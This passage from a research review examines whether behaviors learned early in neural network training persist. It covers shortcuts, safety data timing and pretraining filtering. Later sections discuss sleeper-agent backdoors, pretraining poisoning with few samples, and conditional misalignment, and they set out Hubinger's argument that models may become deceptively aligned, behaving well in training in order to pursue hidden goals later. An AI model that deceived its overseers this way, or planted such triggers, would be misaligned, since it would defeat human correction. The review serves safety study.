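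Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, prove that a similar replacement occurs in a two-layer network. The data have the same four-cluster layout that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied, except that a small share of the training labels are wrong. No straight boundary separates the classes, but the inputs have so many components that the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear function can memorize them all. After one large step of gradient descent, the network approximates such a function. It fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does no better than chance on new examples.

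Over the next steps, the units turn toward the cluster centers and accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. The network still reproduces the wrong training labels, so it has replaced its general rule while keeping the memorized exceptions. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and describes the network's predictions, not how much of the first update remains in the weights.

Memorized exceptions can depend on the general solution. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorized wrong labels in a task with two reasoning steps. Removing the result of the first step impaired the models' memorized answers as well as their correct ones. A network trained to reproduce wrong labels may therefore keep both the general solution and the memorized exceptions.

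### Shortcuts that stay

Shortcuts, too, can survive because they still lower the training loss. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained a two-layer network with 100 units on lists of signs. The label was the product of ten signs (the core feature). The shortcut was the product of four others and matched the label with probability q.

Retraining only the last layer to predict the shortcut on balanced data tested whether the network still represented it. When q was 0.9, the shortcut remained easy to decode after the network had learned the core feature, and the weights behind it stayed large even with regularization. When q was about 0.6, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core feature.

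A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the core feature contributes γ_c to every margin, while the shortcut adds γ_s when it is right and subtracts γ_s when it is wrong. The average logistic loss is

q log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − q) log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

For a fixed γ_c, we can find the γ_s that minimizes this loss:

| Probability q that the shortcut is right | Best γ_s before the core feature is learned | Best γ_s when γ_c is very large |
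|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

Learning the core feature thus only halves the shortcut's best contribution. Qiu and colleagues write that this contribution falls to zero as γ_c grows without limit, but their formula gives ½ log(q/(1 − q)). When γ_c is large, the loss barely depends on γ_s anyway, so its gradient does little to change γ_s in either direction.

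Most units specialized in either the shortcut or the core feature, much like the separate groups in the XOR model described earlier. Retraining the last layer on balanced data made the network more reliable, mainly by reducing the outgoing weights of the shortcut units, which still detected the shortcut afterward.

### Fine-tuning over old mechanisms

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a shortcut in place because nothing in the new data activates it. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a small box to 60% of the images, in a position that revealed the class. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes and tested it in four ways. The last column shows their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning:

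| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but a random image | 83.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could recognize objects, but it still relied on the box when an image had one. Since 40% of the original training images had no box, the network probably already classified such images fairly well, which left few errors for fine-tuning to correct. When every original image had a box, the network had learned only the box shortcut, and fine-tuning replaced it. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate also replaced the shortcut. In both cases, the loss rose along the straight line between the old and new weights.

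Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates such a barrier by design. Within each class, it also brings the average features of images with and without boxes closer together. It therefore trains on images that activate the shortcut, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, and this difference may account for part of its success.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found a similar result in transformers that count letters. In one experiment, they pretrained a model mostly to count a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a, so it could succeed by counting a's and adding one. They call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

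After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. The retraining test gave weaker evidence in this case, since the model needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, compared with 4,500 for a control model. When b's had been more common in pretraining, the retrained model needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

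The researchers also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Of three fine-tuning methods, only one reduced twists to the level of a control model that had never seen them in pretraining. For that method, the shares of stories with a twist were:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
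|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

These percentages are all close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a small sample of stories, so any single difference may be noise. But the loss also fell much faster in the fine-tuned models, and probes detected twists in their activations. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. Such rates are common in practice, but the results may not hold for larger changes to the weights.

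Pretraining can replace early features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia language models after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Low-level features, such as detectors for single words, tended to fade, while features for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger.

### Blocking an early structure

Researchers can also learn what an early structure does by preventing it from forming, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Early in training, some of BERT's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words, start to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model becomes much better at judging grammar soon afterward.

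The researchers added to the loss a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. They measured the results after 100,000 steps, with three random starts per setting:

| Treatment of grammatical attention | Loss on missing words | Accuracy on grammar tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
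| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When a penalty suppressed grammatical attention, the model learned another strategy, and its loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suggest that this strategy uses the whole passage and depends less on which words are close together. When they lifted the penalty before the model had learned the strategy, grammatical attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it afterward, the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention did not occur. Lifting it while the model was learning the strategy produced the worst models.

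Grammatical attention was therefore useful but competed with something else useful. The benefit of brief suppression was small, and no longer significant after longer training. Ordinary models may eventually recover whatever they lose from learning grammatical attention first. But the penalty prevented a structure from forming, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can erase one it already has.

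### What decides the outcome

Whether early structure is erased seems to depend mostly on the training data. In the sign experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the same network kept or lost a shortcut depending on how often the shortcut was right. In the box experiment, fine-tuning left the shortcut in place because none of the new images contradicted it. Weight decay can remove structure that no longer lowers the loss, as in modular addition, but it does not reliably remove a shortcut that still lowers the loss.

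Spare width probably makes it easier for a network to keep old structure, though none of these experiments tested this inference. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, units devoted to the shortcut receive no gradient for the core feature. They note that a small network might then never learn that feature. A wide network can learn it with other units and leave the shortcut units as they are. For example, a ReLU network can compute XOR with four units and a one-sign shortcut with two. If each unit serves only one purpose, a five-unit network has to convert a shortcut unit to complete the XOR rule, while a six-unit network can keep both. Extra width removes the need to reuse the shortcut units, but it doesn't reduce the weight decay penalty on their weights.

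Research on forgetting offers indirect support. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) cites several studies in which wider networks forgot earlier tasks less, with diminishing returns. If width protects useful skills from later training, it may protect shortcuts too. But as noted earlier, width can increase forgetting when features change substantially. *The Importance of Being Lazy* found a trade-off between learning new tasks and remembering old ones, even in simulations of infinitely wide networks.

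## Do unwanted behaviors learned early in a language model survive later training?

Language models learn many behaviors from pretraining text, and developers try to change the unwanted ones in post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. The next step is often preference optimization, which trains the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

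Researchers have studied whether the effects of pretraining survive post-training, whether text seen early in pretraining has a more lasting effect than text seen near the end, and whether model size affects either. Most experiments address only the first question, and an effect that survives post-training may have come from later in pretraining.

### Adding text about AI

In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made an early attempt to shape model behavior by using human preferences during pretraining instead of leaving all correction to fine-tuning. The resulting models, with about 100 million parameters, were less toxic than fine-tuned ones, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026).

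Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with better text. For some models, they added synthetic articles, stories and research papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI did what its developers would want in one set of these documents, and took a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or seeking power, in the other.

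All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers tested them on questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt told the model that it was an AI:

| Change to the pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
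|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Good AI behavior added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AI behavior added in midtraining only | 6% | 20% |
| Good AI behavior added after midtraining | 1% | 14% |
| Bad AI behavior added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AI behavior added in midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Bad AI behavior added after midtraining | 74% | 48% |

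The effects of pretraining survived, since the models' rates of misaligned choices still ranged from 12% to 48% after identical post-training. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered every rate but didn't change their order. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but good examples also helped on 1,503 questions without matching documents. On those questions, the model that saw good behavior throughout chose the misaligned action 10% of the time after post-training, compared with 39% for the model trained on unchanged text.

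The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better than the model with no added text. It also had a lower final rate of bad behavior than the model that saw bad examples only in midtraining, 27% instead of 47%. Those two models had the same midtraining data, but the first had already seen 5 billion tokens of bad examples. If early bad examples left structure that post-training couldn't remove, we would expect its rate to be higher.

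Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. However, this model's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad examples in the data stayed the same. They have no clear explanation for that drop. They trained only one model per condition, so part of the difference could be chance.

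### Filtering text out

Developers can also filter unwanted text out before pretraining, which gives researchers a control model that never learned from it.

Tice and colleagues used a filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other web text. The model trained on the filtered data made misaligned choices 14 percentage points less often than one trained on the unfiltered data before post-training, and 10 points less often afterward. Most of the effect of ordinary web text about AI survived post-training, though a filter this broad could also have removed other text that mattered.

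Filtering training data seems to work well for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* describes it as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models whose weights are public. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content as a test case and found that filtering individual tokens did less harm to the model's other abilities than filtering whole documents. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, and in the largest it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

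Removing harmful text doesn't necessarily produce a safer model, though. Sam and colleagues found that, immediately after pretraining, a model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those they compared. Earlier work suggests that a model without examples of harmful content may fail to recognize a harmful request, which could explain the result. Filtering can also reduce performance. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that with enough computing power and a limited supply of text, using no quality filter can be best, but they measured capabilities, not safety.

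### When safety data should start

Sam and colleagues studied the timing of safety data within pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until the safety data started, they trained the models only on safe text. The safety data consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. In some runs, the researchers also inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text to teach the model to predict the marker when text was harmful.

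They generated answers in two ways. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The steered method, SafeBeam, develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly discards the half for which the model gives the harm marker the highest probability.

With ordinary sampling, models were often safest when the safety data started after 20% or 60% of training, both before and after post-training. After further fine-tuning on math problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless, starting at about 20% was best. SafeBeam generally worked best when training included safety data from the beginning. A linear probe on the activations also distinguished safe from harmful text best in those models. A model can therefore represent harm more clearly without being safer under ordinary sampling.

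The start time also determined how much safety data a model saw. The mixture containing safety data covered all 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, 480 billion with a start at 20%, and 240 billion with a start at 60%. The 0% start didn't do best in every comparison, so more safety data wasn't always better. But an intermediate amount could still be best, and separating the effect of amount from that of timing would require models that see the same amount of safety data at different times.

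Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compares longer and shorter exposure, and can't show whether something learned early would last without reinforcement.

### The same data at different times

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) held the amount of data fixed. They wrote a constitution, a list of values that an AI assistant should follow, and had a language model use it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only during midtraining. Both models then had the same post-training.

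At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the model trained on the reflections throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. It also scored 14 points higher on difficult questions about the constitution. Late reflections worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

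These results support spreading such data across pretraining, but they don't isolate the effect of including it early. The model with the early start saw reflections in every stage, so it might have benefited from the wider spread rather than from the early start.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied the order of training data directly. They took a model with about 1 billion parameters, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained one copy on 500 million tokens of safety text followed by 500 million tokens of filtered web text. They trained another copy in the reverse order. Both copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference optimization, which aimed at helpfulness and weakened those refusals as a side effect.

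Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 21 percentage points when the safety text came last and by 36 points when it came first. The 36-point drop was about as large as the drop in models that saw only web text in their final stage, so another 500 million tokens of ordinary text were enough to remove the protection.

Lu and colleagues also compared a model that ended pretraining on safety text with one that ended on web text. After supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests at similar rates. Both then learned to find greatest common divisors equally well through reinforcement learning, but the refusal rate fell by 6.1 points in the safety-text model and by 16.9 points in the web-text model. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the two models' outputs were about equally harmful. The safety text therefore preserved a general tendency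 to refuse rather than better judgment about harm.

Minder and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found that a model's resistance to harmful requests depends heavily on recent training. The values a model shows in moral dilemmas seem to benefit more from training that starts early, but only the study by Minder and colleagues supports this directly.

Two other studies found that early exposure to certain data improved later capabilities. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict text about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. When they moved part of a fixed supply of music text from post-training into pretraining, the models were worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning. The split that best preserved music performance put some of the text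 in each stage. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* reports that training on abstract data before ordinary language improved later question answering, but the same kind of training afterward did not improve it on average. These experiments suggest that early training can have lasting effects, but they measured useful skills, not unwanted behaviors.

### Resistance to alignment in larger models

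Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, and that larger models do so more strongly. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data together. Suppose the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, and we add a little unrelated fine-tuning data. The theory predicts that

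change in compression of alignment data ≈ k × change in compression of pretraining data,

up to a constant factor. With 550 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of post-training, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, k is about 140. The alignment data would lose far more than the pretraining data.

The order of training doesn't appear in this formula, because the theory considers all the datasets jointly. Under the theory, pretrained behavior persists because the pretraining dataset is larger, not because it comes first. If the theory is right, this persistence can be explained without any special role for early structure.

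To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward) and later copies on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in every comparison. In one comparison using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. This is consistent with a pull toward the pretrained behavior, but the earlier copies' answers might also have been easier for any model to predict.

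In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 safe conversations and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer before the unsafe training but lost their safety faster during it, an effect the researchers call rebound. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost safety faster at first and more slowly later. The pattern also became stronger with more pretraining, in copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

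A simpler explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, including each unsafe one. Their behavior would then worsen quickly even if nothing pulled it back toward pretraining. Ruling this out would require a control model that never had the unsafe behavior, as with other retraining tests.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite relationship with size. Fake public comments added to the pretraining data made the models prefer one of two entities. The preference was about equally strong in models of all sizes before post-training. After the same instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

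Larger models may change more in response to the same fine-tuning data, which would explain both this result and rebound. In larger models, instruction tuning would remove more of a planted preference, and unsafe examples would undo more of the safety training. Neither study tested this explanation, but it does not require early structure to be more firmly fixed in models of one size than another.

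### Planted behaviors

Researchers also plant behaviors to see whether safety training removes them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite this work in arguing that safety measures based only on behavior can miss sophisticated failures. The result shows that one stage of training can fail to remove what an earlier stage taught, but both stages came after pretraining, so the planted behavior isn't early structure in the strict sense.

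Behaviors planted during pretraining are a closer match to unwanted behaviors learned early. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* studied them in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Some lasted through post-training even when the text used to plant them made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* compared models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. As few as 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger, even though the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. Further training on clean data weakened the behavior somewhat.

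By contrast, the protection that Lu and colleagues found depended on the share of safety text. The same 500 million tokens of safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. One possible reason for this difference is that ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger, so further training has little to correct. Refusal is a broader tendency that ordinary conversations and instructions can more easily change.

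*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* summarizes evidence that a model with 72 billion parameters learned planted behaviors more easily than one with 1.5 billion. If models of different sizes are compared only after post-training, a difference between them could come from how easily they learned a behavior or from how well they kept it.

### Width and recovery from bad early data

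*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether width helps a network recover. Harwani and Zheng trained small image classifiers of different widths on randomly labeled images for 30,000 steps. Over the next 120,000 steps, three-quarters of the updates used correct labels and the rest used new random ones. They also trained comparison networks with correct labels for the first 30,000 steps.

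Narrow networks first trained on random labels stayed less accurate than narrow networks first trained on correct ones. The gap shrank sharply with width and almost disappeared in the widest networks. By the end of training, networks of every width had largely lost the ability to reproduce the original random labels, but the damage to later learning remained in the narrow ones.

In the wider networks, the units most active on the random-label task generally overlapped less with those most active on the real task. This suggests that wide networks learned the real task mainly with other units instead of converting the old ones. Harwani and Zheng didn't delete the old units, so they can't tell whether those units still affected the output. They also kept the learning rate constant, and a learning-rate restart might have helped the narrow networks recover.

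The next experiment used language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then on data that was 75% English for the second half. At every size, models that started on something other than English ended with a higher loss on English text than those that started on English.

This experiment provides little evidence that early structure caused the remaining gap, which could be explained simply by too little training on English. Over the whole run, the models that started on English saw 2.3 times as much English as the others. The researchers found that each half was largely long enough for the loss to level off, but the models had very little data for their size. The largest, with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, and the smallest trained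 on 2.9. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and a token usually covers several bytes.

Minder and colleagues also found that early data helped more at a larger scale. On moral dilemmas, the advantage of introducing reflections from the start grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion. But they also trained the larger model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, which is almost three times as many tokens per parameter. The larger advantage could come from model size, longer training or both.

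### Lingering structure or simpler causes

The strongest evidence that early structure can remain hidden comes from models that behave alike until they are trained further. Lu and colleagues compared two models that refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but further training weakened refusal much more in one than in the other. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on the music text until performance stopped improving. Models that had seen some of the text during pretraining were no better at music immediately afterward, but they lost less of that ability when fine-tuned on chemistry.

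Minder and colleagues found another trace of pretraining when they removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen reflections throughout pretraining still cited that article 21% as often as it did with the full post-training data, while a model pretrained without reflections never cited it. The first model's tendency to cite the article must therefore have come from pretraining.

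All three cases involve something the developers wanted to keep. Unwanted behaviors could persist in the same way, or because later training contains too few relevant examples. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar behavior by the AI itself. This mismatch could explain why post-training lowered the unfiltered model's misalignment rate only from 45% to 41%.

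More post-training of the same kind might not have helped. When Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, resistance to jailbreaks improved quickly, then leveled off once the share reached about 5%. Choices in moral dilemmas hardly changed. The safety examples addressed harmful requests, so this too could reflect a mismatch between the training examples and the dilemmas rather than show that pretrained values are hard to change.

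*Conditional misalignment* shows more clearly how a behavior can survive because later training doesn't reach it. Researchers made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned through fine-tuning, then trained them on increasing numbers of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers became rarer on standard tests but persisted when the prompt set up a coding task, even after the largest amount of corrective training. This misalignment came from fine-tuning, like the triggered behaviors in *Sleeper Agents*, but behavior from pretraining could survive in the same way.

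In the extreme case, a model's good and bad dispositions produce identical answers throughout post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* points out that post-training then cannot correct the bad disposition.

Small amounts of relevant data can make a large difference. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models' rate of compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%, whether or not the model had seen reflections in pretraining. For this behavior, the content of the final training stage mattered more than when the model first learned the behavior.

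## Does the path of training decide what a model becomes?

Two training runs can use the same data and objective but start from different random weights or take the examples in a different order. Training has high path dependence if such differences substantially change the final model, and low path dependence if almost every run reaches the same kind of model.

Suppose a network can learn either feature A or feature B first. Several things could happen next:

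| What happens next | If A came first | If B came first | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network goes on to learn the other feature | Ends with A and B | Ends with A and B | Low |
| A leads to feature C and B leads to feature D, and C and D exclude each other | Ends with C | Ends with D | High |
| The same happens, but a later feature E replaces both C and D | Ends with E | Ends with E | Low |

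Gradient starvation could keep a network from learning both C and D, because a network that already has C may have too few errors left to learn D from. Grokking resembles the case with feature E, since a general algorithm eventually replaces the memorized answers. Someone who compared the runs before E appeared would see a stable difference and wrongly expect it to last.

High path dependence makes early checks more useful. A developer who finds D partway through training can expect it to remain, and may be able to steer the next run toward C. But two developers with slightly different training recipes could get very different models.

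### Good behavior with the wrong cause

Path dependence matters most when a model's behavior in training can't show what kind of model it is. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it has goals of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue them later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compares such a model with two others that behave equally well. One has the developers' intended goal as its own, and the other tries to find out what the developers want and do it. Hubinger assumes that training is so varied that a model must fully understand the intended goal to do well.

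If path dependence is high, the argument goes like this:

1. The model first learns proxies, which are simple goals that usually coincide with the intended one. In one experiment, a program played a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of getting the coin.
2. Training improves both the proxies and the model's understanding of the world, with diminishing returns from each. The model therefore comes to understand how its training works before its proxies are perfect.
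3. The model now knows more about what training rewards than its proxies reflect, so using that knowledge would improve its performance. Training could replace the proxies with a precise reference to the developers' wishes, but it would have to correct many slightly wrong versions first. Turning the proxies into long-term goals is a smaller change. A model that wants coins in the distant future has a reason to do whatever training rewards now.
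4. The model's behavior is then as good as its understanding allows, whichever proxies it started with, so training has no further reason to change them.

As with the scanner mark, training would stop changing the early structure once it caused no errors, so the proxies the model happened to learn first would become its permanent goals.

If path dependence is low, the order of learning doesn't matter, so Hubinger asks which kind of model the training process favors overall. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas the intended goal may need a long description. Under a strict preference for simplicity, each extra bit of description halves a model's odds, so a model with a description 10 bits shorter is favored by about 1,000 to one. A preference for fast computation works against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out why good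 behavior serves its goal. Hubinger expects this preference to be too weak to help much, since larger models compute more and generalize better.

Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence, but expects deception by default whether path dependence is high or low. He presents both cases as simplified stories about tendencies that researchers understand poorly, and he doesn't know whether developers would have to overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits or 10,000.

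### Understanding first or goals first?

The main reply is that early understanding supports the opposite conclusion. A model pretrained on text already has concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical limits before fine-tuning gives it any lasting goals, so fine-tuning can attach the model's goals to those concepts. Even if the concepts are slightly wrong, the model has no separate goal to protect, so correcting its mistakes in training moves its concept of the goal closer to what the developers want.

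The reply also disputes that training would turn proxies into long-term goals. Deception benefits the model only if it cares more about what happens after training than about what it gives up now. Extending its planning horizon from one minute to two doesn't meet that condition, so there may be no gradient toward long-term goals for training to follow.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a model acquires lasting goals before or after it has a good concept of the intended goal. A model that acquires lasting goals first can end up using its growing understanding of training to pursue them. If it has the concept first, training can correct its goals while it still has no reason to hide them.

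Hubinger's argument for low path dependence also relies on counting possible goals, but such counts can be poor predictors of what training finds. In the lottery ticket experiments, training succeeded far less often than the number of subnetworks would predict.

The reply has weaknesses too. A model can understand what people want without having that as its goal. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, so training might reward the pursuit of high ratings instead of the intended goal. A model that pursued high ratings wouldn't necessarily be deceptively aligned, but it would still have the wrong goal. A vague early concept might also become fixed as a goal before training refines it. Even a reasonable short-term goal may not last, because once the model can plan far ahead, many long-term goals would produce equally good behavior in training.

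Repeated training runs show how much the path of training can change a network, but they can't settle this dispute because they mostly involve image classifiers and small language models rather than systems with long-term goals.

### When a run settles on a solution

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when training settles on a particular solution. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random variations of the images. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their final weights.

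| Network | Images | Training completed before the copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the researchers split the larger networks at initialization, some mixtures of the copies' final weights did no better than guessing. Splitting later also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length training run after every split and got the same results.

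For ResNet-20, the 3% mark is step 2,000, which is roughly where rewinding to a later step stopped improving the pruned network in the experiments on early training. Similarly, a sparse network from iterative pruning reached full accuracy only if its own copies ended up connected.

The early path thus determines which region of the loss landscape a network ends up in, but this barely affected accuracy. ResNet-20s trained from different initial weights averaged 91.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The copies also kept training on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would keep its early features if the data changed.

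### Equal scores, different rules

Models with similar accuracy on ordinary test examples can behave very differently on other examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

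All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested whether the models treated one sentence as following from another if it contained the same words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%.

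Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that these differences correspond to separate regions of the loss landscape. From the same 100 models, they compared those that did best on the word-overlap test with those that did worst. The loss stayed low along the line between two models from the same group but rose between models from different groups. A model's region predicted its strategy much better than how sharply the loss curved around it.

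They also followed models during fine-tuning on another task, judging whether two questions are duplicates. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved toward the group that generalized better, but models well inside either group moved further into it. This is close to the case in which features C and D exclude each other, and it suggests that an early check could predict which strategy a model will use. But the two groups of sentence models also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the loss landscape may not have been the only way to tell them apart.

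A larger model can vary more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large on a small paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. Some of this variation comes from the particular test examples, and correcting for it lowers the estimates to 0.21 and 2.08 points. The larger model's variance is then about 100 times as high. BERT-Large is deeper as well as wider, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

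### Pretraining over many seeds

Fine-tuning uses relatively little data, so pretraining might be more consistent. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run used a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and how the text was split into batches.

Accuracy was similar across seeds in most cases, and the models learned grammatical and other linguistic information at similar times. But they often disagreed on individual multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

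κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25%, as it could be with four answer choices, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that kappa peaked early because all the models initially chose the same wrong answers.

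*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the full probabilities that models assign to the next token, because other measures can make models look more alike than they are. For example, if two simple language models differ only in how confident they are, their predictions can correlate almost perfectly.

Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, became abnormal long before accuracy fell. This suggests early warning signs exist, but van der Wal and colleagues could not use them to predict final accuracy reliably until at least step 120,000, or 84% of the way through training.

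### Wider networks agree more

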